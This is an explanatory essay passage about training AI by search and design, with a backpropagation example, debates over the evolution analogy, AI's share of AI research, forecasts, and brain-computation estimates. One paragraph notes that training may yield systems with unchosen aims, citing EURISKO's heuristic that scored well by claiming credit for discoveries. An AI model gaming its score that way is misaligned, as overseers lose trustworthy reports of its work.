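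Once the model can predict text well, developers train it on example conversations and on tasks whose results a computer can score, such as programming problems. A minimal program for training a language model needs only a few hundred lines of code, although the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips is far longer.

### Backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates the slopes by working backwards from the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. A network with two parameters is enough to show how it works.

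This network multiplies its input *x* by *w*<sub>1</sub> to get *h*, then multiplies *h* by *w*<sub>2</sub> to get its output *y*. If *x* = 2, *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 3, then *h* = 2 and *y* = 6. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the error is the square of the difference, which is 16. The slopes are:

for *y*: 2 × (6 − 10) = −8

for *w*<sub>2</sub>: −8 × *h* = −16

for *h*: −8 × *w*<sub>2</sub> = −24

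for *w*<sub>1</sub>: −24 × *x* = −48

After the first line, each slope is an earlier slope multiplied by a number the computer already has. With a step size of 0.01, *w*<sub>1</sub> becomes 1.48 and *w*<sub>2</sub> becomes 3.16. The output is now 9.35, and the error has fallen from 16 to 0.42.

The same procedure works for any number of parameters. In a large network, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produced the output. So the computer can find the slope for every parameter with about as much computation as three forward passes. It would need a trillion forward passes to find the slopes of a trillion parameters by changing them one at a time. An evolutionary trial yields a single score for the whole candidate, which doesn't show which changes helped.

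The trillion slopes all come from the same few examples, so they are not independent of one another. They are also valid only for small changes, so they give no information about very different designs that might work better. Evolutionary search can try such designs, and it can change things that have no slope, such as the number of layers or a line of code.

Reinforcement learning lies between the two. If a model writes a proof and a checker marks it right or wrong, the whole attempt gets a single score, as in evolution. The computer can't calculate slopes through the checker, but it can calculate them through the model, which gave a probability to every word it wrote. The computer uses these slopes to adjust the model so that the words of successful attempts become more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. This works only if some attempts succeed. A network with random parameters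 would almost never write a correct proof, so developers start from a model that has already learned from text.

### Forty-six million years of typing

Mistral Large 4, a language model of October 2026 from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters. If each takes up 16 binary digits, the labour of writing them at Turing's pace of 1,000 digits a day would be:

1.05 × 10<sup>12</sup> parameters × 16 digits = 1.68 × 10<sup>13</sup> digits

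1.68 × 10<sup>13</sup> digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 1.68 × 10<sup>10</sup> days

1.68 × 10<sup>10</sup> days ÷ 365 ≈ 46 million worker-years

That is about 15,000 times Turing's estimate for his whole machine. But the size of the file greatly overstates how much useful information it contains. Before training, the file is the same size but contains only random numbers. Engineers can often round trained parameters to 4 digits each with little loss, which cuts the labour to about 12 million worker-years. Many different files also describe the same system, because swapping two units together with all their connections changes the file but not the system's behaviour.

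In experiments with invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about 2 binary digits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the work would take at most 6 million worker-years. A programmer could copy much of this knowledge from reference books, and might express the rest more compactly than a network does. Nobody knows how much shorter the hand-written version could be. If it were a thousand times shorter than the original file, writing it would still take 46,000 worker-years, assuming people knew what to write.

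### Design or search

People designed the training program but not what it produces. Gradient descent counts as a search, since it uses a candidate's score to choose the next one. It differs from evolution because it works on one candidate instead of a population, and it calculates a good change instead of relying on chance to produce one.

Under some conditions, evolution and gradient descent follow the same path. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves this for one of the simplest kinds of evolution, in which a single network's parameters mutate at random. The computer keeps every mutation that lowers the error, and keeps one that raises it by Δ*L* with probability e<sup>−βΔ*L*</sup>, where a larger β means stricter selection.

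Suppose the error has slope *g* for some parameter, and the mutations come from a bell curve of width σ. Increases and decreases are equally common, but the computer rejects a few of the harmful ones. If the mutations are small, the average movement per trial is

−(βσ<sup>2</sup>/2) × *g*,

which is a gradient descent step with a step size of βσ<sup>2</sup>/2. With β = 1, σ = 0.01 and *g* = 1, the average movement is 0.00005, while each mutation moves the parameter at random by about 0.01, or 200 times as far. It takes about 40,000 trials for the useful movement to catch up with the accumulated noise. Gradient descent makes the useful movement without the noise.

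The correspondence is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero, but in simulations it holds approximately for larger ones. The result is similar to the theorem by Sarkar and colleagues that evolution strategies approach the true gradient in large networks. Both results concern small changes to a network's parameters, so they do not apply to evolution that combines parts of two parents or rewrites programs.

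### Byrnes's case against the evolution analogy

Some researchers expect people to create general AI much as evolution created the brain, with gradient descent in the role of natural selection. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued against this in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly the same as human-level AI.) He is objecting to a scenario with three features:

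- An automatic "outer" algorithm searches for an "inner" one.
- The outer algorithm does the real design work, so people can't explain how the inner one operates.
- The finished inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, with the outer one switched off.

Byrnes thinks a system with any two of these features is plausible, but not one with all three. He prefers an analogy that has no place for natural selection:

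| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code that engineers write for training and running the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained system behaves |

One of his arguments is that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, just as they designed aeroplanes. That is a little less true now. AutoML-Zero had already rediscovered gradient descent in 2020, and in 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that an automatic search had found a reinforcement learning rule that beat hand-designed ones on Atari games. Still, people invented most of the rules that train the leading language models.

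Byrnes's explanation is that automatic design suits algorithms that run quickly but are too complicated for people to work out, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A single run of a learning algorithm can take weeks on a supercomputer, but its principles are simple enough for people to work out. If every candidate in a search had to learn about the world from scratch, a single trial might take months. Rather than wait decades while the search made one small change after another, programmers would look at the results, form hypotheses and fix the algorithm themselves.

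He adds that a design found by search would run slowly. Networks with the same architecture perform almost the same steps on a chip, whatever they have learned, and most of these steps multiply tables of numbers. Training may find a way to sort a list by multiplication, but an ordinary sorting program would be enormously faster. Coding agents now avoid some of this inefficiency, because a language model that has to sort a million numbers can write an ordinary sorting program and run it.

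Byrnes found it harder to dismiss a version of the scenario in which training produces a system that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can then extend it indefinitely while its parameters stay fixed. He still doubted it for two reasons. First, the more biology a system already knows, the less the ability to learn from a biology textbook helps it pass a quiz on the book. Second, the core problem of building up an understanding of the world would have to be solved twice, by gradient descent during training and by some unknown method inside the network afterwards. He thought developers would instead keep the training algorithm running while people used the system.

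So far they have mostly not done that, and the systems with fixed parameters have gone further than he expected. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview above 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure. A model can't do that much work without figuring out new things along the way. But a person can keep extending their knowledge for years, which is far more than this, so Byrnes may yet be right about human-level AI.

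### Pope's objections and what remains of the analogy

Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, wrote *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* in response to the prediction that AI will suddenly become far more capable, as humanity did. He thinks humanity's jump had a cause that AI training lacks.

In most animal species, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes remain. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic changes. These inputs are guesses, but the ratio is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they were far off.

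AI developers do not waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computation into one large model. They don't train millions of small models for billions of steps each, delete them all and then slightly adjust the design. They do start each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each uses several times more computation than the last, so reusing the old work would save comparatively little. He thinks rapid progress could still come from AI systems that do AI research.

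If training resembles a lifetime of learning and not the whole of evolution, as Pope's comparison suggests, Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is the wrong benchmark. A brain performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in its first 30 years, and the largest known training run used about 500 times that. This doesn't show that enough computation is available, because a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped and a network starts with random numbers. Some of the computation used in training may go toward making up for that difference.

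Defenders of the analogy can accept all this and make a narrower claim. Natural selection and gradient descent both keep what produces good results, regardless of how it works or what else it does. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented contraception. Training may produce systems with aims that nobody chose, much as EURISKO produced a heuristic that scored well by taking credit for discoveries. Pope replies that people today grew up in a different environment from their ancestors, so they are the product of different training, not one trained system that met new conditions.

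The analogy also has limits when applied to motives. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, argues that even aliens would plausibly share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive. A network in training does not compete with other networks for food or mates, although developers may reward it for winning.

Byrnes, Pope and their opponents all expect that people would build human-level AI by writing the learning algorithm and having the computer find most of the content. They disagree mainly about how much of the *method* of thinking the computer will also find, and how predictable the result will be.

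### Researchers as the outer loop

Researchers still have to find good architectures, objectives and update rules. They do this by trying out ideas on small models and keeping those that work, much as Turing imagined an experimenter doing with child machines. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, the company reliably predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. A thousand experiments at the smallest of these sizes would together use a tenth of the final run's computation. Like evolution, the process uses trial and selection, but researchers use their understanding to choose most of the changes.

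Language models are now taking over some of this work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

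In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that by its own measurements it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the progress. Help Net Security reported in September that humans had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that in ordinary software work, AI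 raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September.

If AI had greatly accelerated research, the models should be improving faster. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, only slightly more than the 14 a year in Epoch AI's trend since September 2024. The index could fail to show an acceleration if further progress is getting harder, or if most of the automation is too recent to have affected a finished model. But it shows no sign of the strong feedback that Pope considers possible.

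### How near trained systems are to human level

In about 2019, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collected published reasons for pessimism. Critics argued that the methods of the time needed too much data and could not acquire causal models, abstract rules or common sense. They also pointed to old unsolved problems, such as open-ended question answering. At least that example is out of date, since answering open-ended questions is now one of the most common uses of language models. Training still requires huge amounts of data, but this has not stopped progress.

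AI has recently improved very quickly on tests designed to be hard for it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent when run with the foundation's standard software, and at 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's method for managing long inputs. The foundation did not conclude that Astra was a general intelligence. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's September report.

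Whether a system is human-level also depends on its weakest domains, and tests like these, with clear rules and checkable answers, mostly measure its strengths. The failed research projects in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had neither and better show what is missing, though two projects are a very small sample. Trained systems are far above most people in some domains but have not yet shown that they can match them in long, open-ended work.

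Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take. In July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 from its experts and 2047 from people with unusually good forecasting records, assuming general AI arrives before 2100.

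Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's definition requires a system better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a higher bar than Metaculus sets for its weak version. The institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But there is also a real disagreement. Anthropic expects models to handle tasks that take people weeks in 2027 if current trends continue, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun told the magazine Alliancy in September that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Nobody can settle this by extrapolating test scores, because LeCun claims the scores leave out something essential.

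### A proof that it cannot be done?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning human-like thought is mathematically infeasible, which would mean that the trend has to stop somewhere. The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour, consisting of pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, present or future, and has to find a program *A* of limited length that behaves somewhat like a person.

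The requirement is deliberately weak. If *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains those that are human-like in situation *s*, then the program must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like, and the fraction is the probability that a random choice would. With 16 possible behaviours, of which 2 are human-like, a random choice succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. The program only has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*), where *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success also can't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

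The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives strings of binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gives the right label every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer has to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning the time needed grows unmanageably with the length of the strings. Like most such results, it depends on assumptions that are widely believed but unproven.

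Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The computer could run it on the labelled strings, as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on new strings. If the program did better than chance, a perfect one would have to exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. The learning method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They infer that any AI produced in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human only in undemanding tests.

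Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the gap in the proof, which requires the learning method to work on any strings and labels that a fast program could generate. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn very well from people and fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Legg's theorem has a similar limit, because it covers sequences that nobody would ever need to predict.

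The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs" would prove that no computer can learn to label the ImageNet photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. Guerzhoy notes that the same substitution would rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower limit on the real difficulty, because Dr Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. But they also gave her a harder task, learning from any source, and they have not shown that her advantages outweigh the added difficulty. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. Finding one behaviour that is hard to learn, such as writing in a code with a secret random key, would not be enough, because an AI can be useful without predicting that.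 The repaired proof would also have to allow for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a method good at some problems, as convolutional networks are with pictures.

An AI could also match human abilities without behaving like a person. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without being able to predict their moves. Even a valid proof that human behaviour is hard to imitate would therefore not rule out human-level AI.

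In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from the existence of people, though he does not claim to have proved that learning can succeed. If a physical process on Earth produced human language, and producing creatures capable of language is intractable, then either the standard assumptions about intractable problems are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the assumptions.

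Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario describes this kind of extraordinary luck, and an observation selection effect would keep the people who benefited from noticing it. Guerzhoy's argument is therefore only as strong as the case against that scenario. It is also unnecessary as a reply to van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from arbitrary data, which neither evolution nor a child has ever had to do.

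## What a brain-equivalent machine would have to reproduce

The human brain already does everything human-level AI would have to do, so engineers could try to build its equivalent instead of training or evolving something new. How hard this would be depends on which features of the brain the machine has to reproduce.

### Three grades of equivalence

A machine could match a brain's computing capacity, performing as many useful operations each second and storing as much information. It could match the brain's behaviour, responding to situations as a person might. Or it could match the brain's internal processes at a stated level of detail, such as every signal between cells or every molecule.

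A machine can have the brain's computing capacity without its abilities or internal processes. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, performs about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, more than many estimates for the brain, but it cannot hold a conversation without a suitable program. A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a careful bookkeeper, but nothing inside it resembles a neuron. A perfect brain simulation that took a year to simulate one second would have the right processes but far too little computing capacity to hold a conversation.

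Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom make a similar distinction in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces its internal causes, at some suitable level of description. Human-level AI needs only to match human abilities, so it doesn't have to be an emulation.

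### The brain in numbers

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron, it triggers the release of chemicals that make that neuron more or less likely to spike. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

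Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second, though some can fire more than 100 times a second. Recordings tend to overrepresent the busiest cells, so he relies mostly on energy use. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, and according to one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than that.

### Estimates of the computing needed

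Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects light and does the first stage of visual processing. It sends the brain about a million reports of edges and movements, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each such detection, so Moravec (1998) calculates:

10<sup>6</sup> detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

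10<sup>9</sup> × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large = 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10<sup>13</sup>. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. By his own measure he was about right, since the best graphics cards for home computers now perform around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

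Moravec's retina-based measure is doubtful because the retina may do more than detect edges and movement, and the rest of the brain may not work like a retina. Some neural networks that predict how individual retinal cells fire need at least 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s per cell. For a million cells, that comes to 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the whole retina.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a method that counts events at synapses:

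10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> events per second

If all that matters about a spike is how much it raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage, each event takes one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per event to cover more complicated effects, including learning, which gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on whether the model is very simple or as detailed as Hodgkin–Huxley. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, that is again 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10 per cent.

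Two other methods serve as rough checks. Since erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. AI Impacts estimated how much neurons communicate and assumed that brains have the same ratio of communication to calculation as computers. That gives about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether the assumption is true.

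Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain in real time at various levels of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of things to track by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 |
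| Spikes of individual neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 |
| Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 |
| The same, with concentrations of small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| The same, with proteins and gene activity | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

Carlsmith points out that the figure for spikes, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, is ten times too low by its own method. The assumptions are 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>.

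Carlsmith's central estimate is 10,000 times lower than that corrected figure, although both concern networks of spiking neurons. Most of the gap arises because Sandberg and Bostrom update each connection 1,000 times a second whether or not a spike arrives, while Carlsmith counts an operation only when one does, which is at most once a second on average. The far larger numbers further down the table come from tracking more things inside each cell, and tracking them more often.

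The researchers also estimated different things. Moravec and Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much it would take to reproduce the way the brain does it. Carlsmith compares the search for a single "equivalent" number of FLOP/s to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. You can work out how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that does the same job, but the steel bridge contains no particular number of bricks.

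Counting parts can also give far too high a figure. Carlsmith applies the method to the V100, a computer chip with 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors (tiny switches) that can each change about a billion times a second. Counting one FLOP per change would give 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10<sup>14</sup>, so someone who did not know how the chip worked would overestimate its capacity by a factor of 200,000. If the brain similarly uses many neurons to represent one quantity, even 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s could be more than enough to match it.

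### Comparison with the hardware of 2026

Storing one number of 4 bytes for the strength of each synapse would take:

10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 4 bytes = 400 terabytes

10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 4 bytes = 4,000 terabytes

This may be more precision than necessary, since one study Carlsmith cites found evidence for about 4.7 bits per synapse, which would fit into a single byte. But the computer must also store which neurons each synapse connects. Telling 86 billion neurons apart takes 37 bits, or nearly 5 bytes, unless the program uses more compact addresses. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes per connection in all, which is how they arrive at 8,000 terabytes.

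The processor has to read those numbers as well as store them. The table compares what a simple brain model requires with what one Nvidia B200 AI chip and El Capitan provide.

| | Simple brain model | One B200 | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Memory, in terabytes | 400 to 4,000 | 0.19 | 5,400 |
| Bytes read per second, if only spikes count | 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
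| Bytes read per second, if every synapse updates each millisecond | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Power, in watts | 20 (the brain itself) | 1,000 | 30 million |

A single B200 performs more operations per second than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but it can store fewer than one in 2,000 of the brain's synapses. Storing them all would take about 2,000 to 21,000 chips, which would draw 2 to 21 megawatts, at least 100,000 times as much as a brain. So memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic for models of this kind. El Capitan has enough of both, and it can read its memory fast enough if synapses need updating only when a spike arrives. If every synapse must be updated each millisecond, it is 2 to 20 times too slow. These estimates leave out the time signals take to travel between chips.

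Computers with as much computing capacity as a brain therefore probably exist already, though they are far less efficient. No computer comes close to the capacity that the more detailed brain emulations would need.

### What makes a copy difficult

Reproducing the brain's activity in hardware would require measuring a brain as well as building a large enough machine. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, or 50 millionths of a millimetre, and most participants at the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report thought that a scan would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres contains about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> blocks of that size. At one byte per block, the images would take up about a billion terabytes. A brain 15 centimetres long would yield about three million slices 50 nanometres thick, and a computer would have to match every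 cut fibre with its continuation in the next slice.

A map of the wiring, or connectome, leaves out how each cell behaves. According to one expert Carlsmith interviewed, a neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel, the pores that control its electrical activity. Neuroscientists can't record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they have trouble finding out how it would respond to a realistic pattern of inputs. Researchers building an emulation from a dead, sliced brain would have to infer such properties from images of the slices. Researchers have had a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

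Nobody knows how much of this detail matters. Emulation can succeed only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level below which details matter only through their average effect. Computers have it, because a program runs the same way whatever the exact currents in the transistors, but turbulent water does not, because small eddies can change large ones. Most of the workshop's participants thought the right level for the brain lay between spikes and concentrations of small molecules, a range across which the computing power required varies by a factor of at least a million. A few favoured simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need details of how proteins combine.

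The evidence is mixed on how much fine detail a machine would have to reproduce. Stimulating a single neuron can influence what an animal does, so small disturbances sometimes have large effects. But the brain's own noise constantly shifts the timing of spikes without stopping people from thinking, which suggests that much of the fine detail is dispensable. An emulation also only has to stay within the range of what the original brain might have done, so it need not match the original spike for spike.

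The machine would also have to reproduce learning. Synapses change over periods from milliseconds to years, and a copy that left this out might talk like the original but would form no lasting memories. Neurons also release chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells, and glia, which are brain cells other than neurons, may take part too. In zebrafish, certain glia seem to track how long the animal's actions have been failing and then make it change its behaviour. Carlsmith thinks that such signals add little to the computing needed, because most are slow, imprecise or rare. They can still be hard to copy, because an emulation's builders may not know that a process exists, and leaving out even one that takes hardly any computing can ruin the emulation.

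Finally, the builders would need a way to tell whether the copy was right. Models of the retina can reproduce most of the variation in a cell's firing, but one researcher told Carlsmith that a model with a good score might still miss a tiger in the bushes. Deeper in the brain, neuroscientists often don't know what a circuit is for, so they can't say which errors matter. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a series of increasingly strict tests. An emulation should first produce typical brain activity such as sleep and waking, then all the behaviour and learning normal for the species, and finally the memories and skills of the individual. The strictest behavioural test is whether friends can tell the copy from the person, but a failure would not show which of the 10<sup>15</sup> synapses is wrong.

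### Copying without understanding

Engineers who work from understood principles can leave out whatever a design doesn't need, and when something fails they can usually trace the cause. Copying the brain requires less theory, because the builders don't need to know why its parts produce intelligence. But Sandberg and Bostrom concede that in practice the builders need some understanding to decide what to measure and to recognise success.

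The two approaches lie at the ends of a range. In an essay on Edge, Moravec writes that imitating the brain in larger functional units would take less computing, but that finding efficient programs for those units would be harder. Programmers building an emulator that tracks molecules would mostly need to know physics, but they would also need an impossibly powerful computer. An emulator that treats whole brain regions as units might run on modest hardware, but its programmers would have to know what each region does.

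Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how well the methods of neuroscience reveal such functions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they studied a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s computer chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results. They could also observe and change every transistor, which nobody can do with a brain's neurons.

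One method was to disable the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains. Nearly half made no difference, and nearly half stopped all three games. A few stopped only one game. Each of these does a small, general job that one game needs and the others don't, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also analysed the wiring and looked for patterns in the activity. They found plenty of structure but concluded, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that the methods "do not meaningfully describe the hierarchy of information processing in the microprocessor".

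Jonas and Kording had complete data on a microprocessor, yet the neuroscience methods they applied did not explain how it worked. This is strong evidence that more data alone will not be enough to understand the brain. The same methods may do better on a brain, however, and brain damage has taught neurologists a good deal about which regions people need for speech or sight.

The 6502 chip has also been copied successfully. Enthusiasts photographed a real one, traced its transistors and wires, and used the tracing to build a simulation that could run the original games. They needed to know how a transistor behaves, but not what each circuit was for. All the transistors on the chip follow a few simple rules, whereas neurons are far more varied and their rules are still partly unknown. The simulation was also inefficient. One version ran at about a thousand clock cycles a second on a computer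 that ran at a billion, so simulating each cycle of the old chip took about a million cycles on the new one.

### Hanson on understanding 99 per cent of the brain

Robin Hanson thinks copying the brain will probably succeed before understanding it does. His argument in *How Good 99% Brains?* relies on two measures of a part of a software system: its lines of code, which roughly reflect how hard it was to create, and the memory and processing it uses. These can differ enormously. A video program may spend nearly all its time in a short routine that decodes pictures, while thousands of lines for menus, file formats and error messages hardly ever run.

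Hanson argues that brain volume is more like resources than lines of code, since all parts of the brain seem to be about equally active. The easiest parts to understand are probably those with the least code, so the easiest quarter of the brain by volume might contain 1 per cent of the code or less. Scientists who understood 99 per cent of the volume could still be very far from building anything as useful as a whole brain.

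The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, shows that a simple neuron count can be misleading. It has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 per cent of its mass. Some people born without one reportedly had only mildly affected intelligence, though others had serious impairments.

Hanson's argument assumes that the brain's abilities come from a great many separate parts, each of which somebody must understand. He acknowledges that his opponents expect a concise theory of intelligence instead, but he prefers the analogy to ordinary software. The genome's limited size is some reason to think that a newborn brain contains less "code" than he supposes, and that much of an adult's ability comes from learning. A reader replying to his post adds that machine learning can extract such content from data, as language models have since done. Hanson's argument is therefore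 strong against a plan to understand the brain and rebuild it piece by piece, but much weaker as a reason to expect emulation before any other kind of human-level AI.

### Kassan's sceptical case and the lesson of flight

The computer scientist Peter Kassan thought neither would arrive. In his 2006 *Skeptic* article *A.I. Gone Awry*, he objects that no realistic computer model of a synapse or a neuron existed, let alone one of how glia affect them. He estimates that describing each synapse takes at least ten thousand numbers. Even with one line of code for each of the cortex's 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, he calculates that the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows and contain 20 trillion errors. Large software projects also fail more often than small ones.

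It matters a great deal whether the brain's complexity would have to be in the program or in the data. Programmers can write one rule for a type of synapse and apply it a trillion times, as they do with the connections of a neural network, and an error in one stored number doesn't necessarily stop the program. Kassan admits that the program might be simple and all the complexity in the data, but he calls the distinction unimportant.

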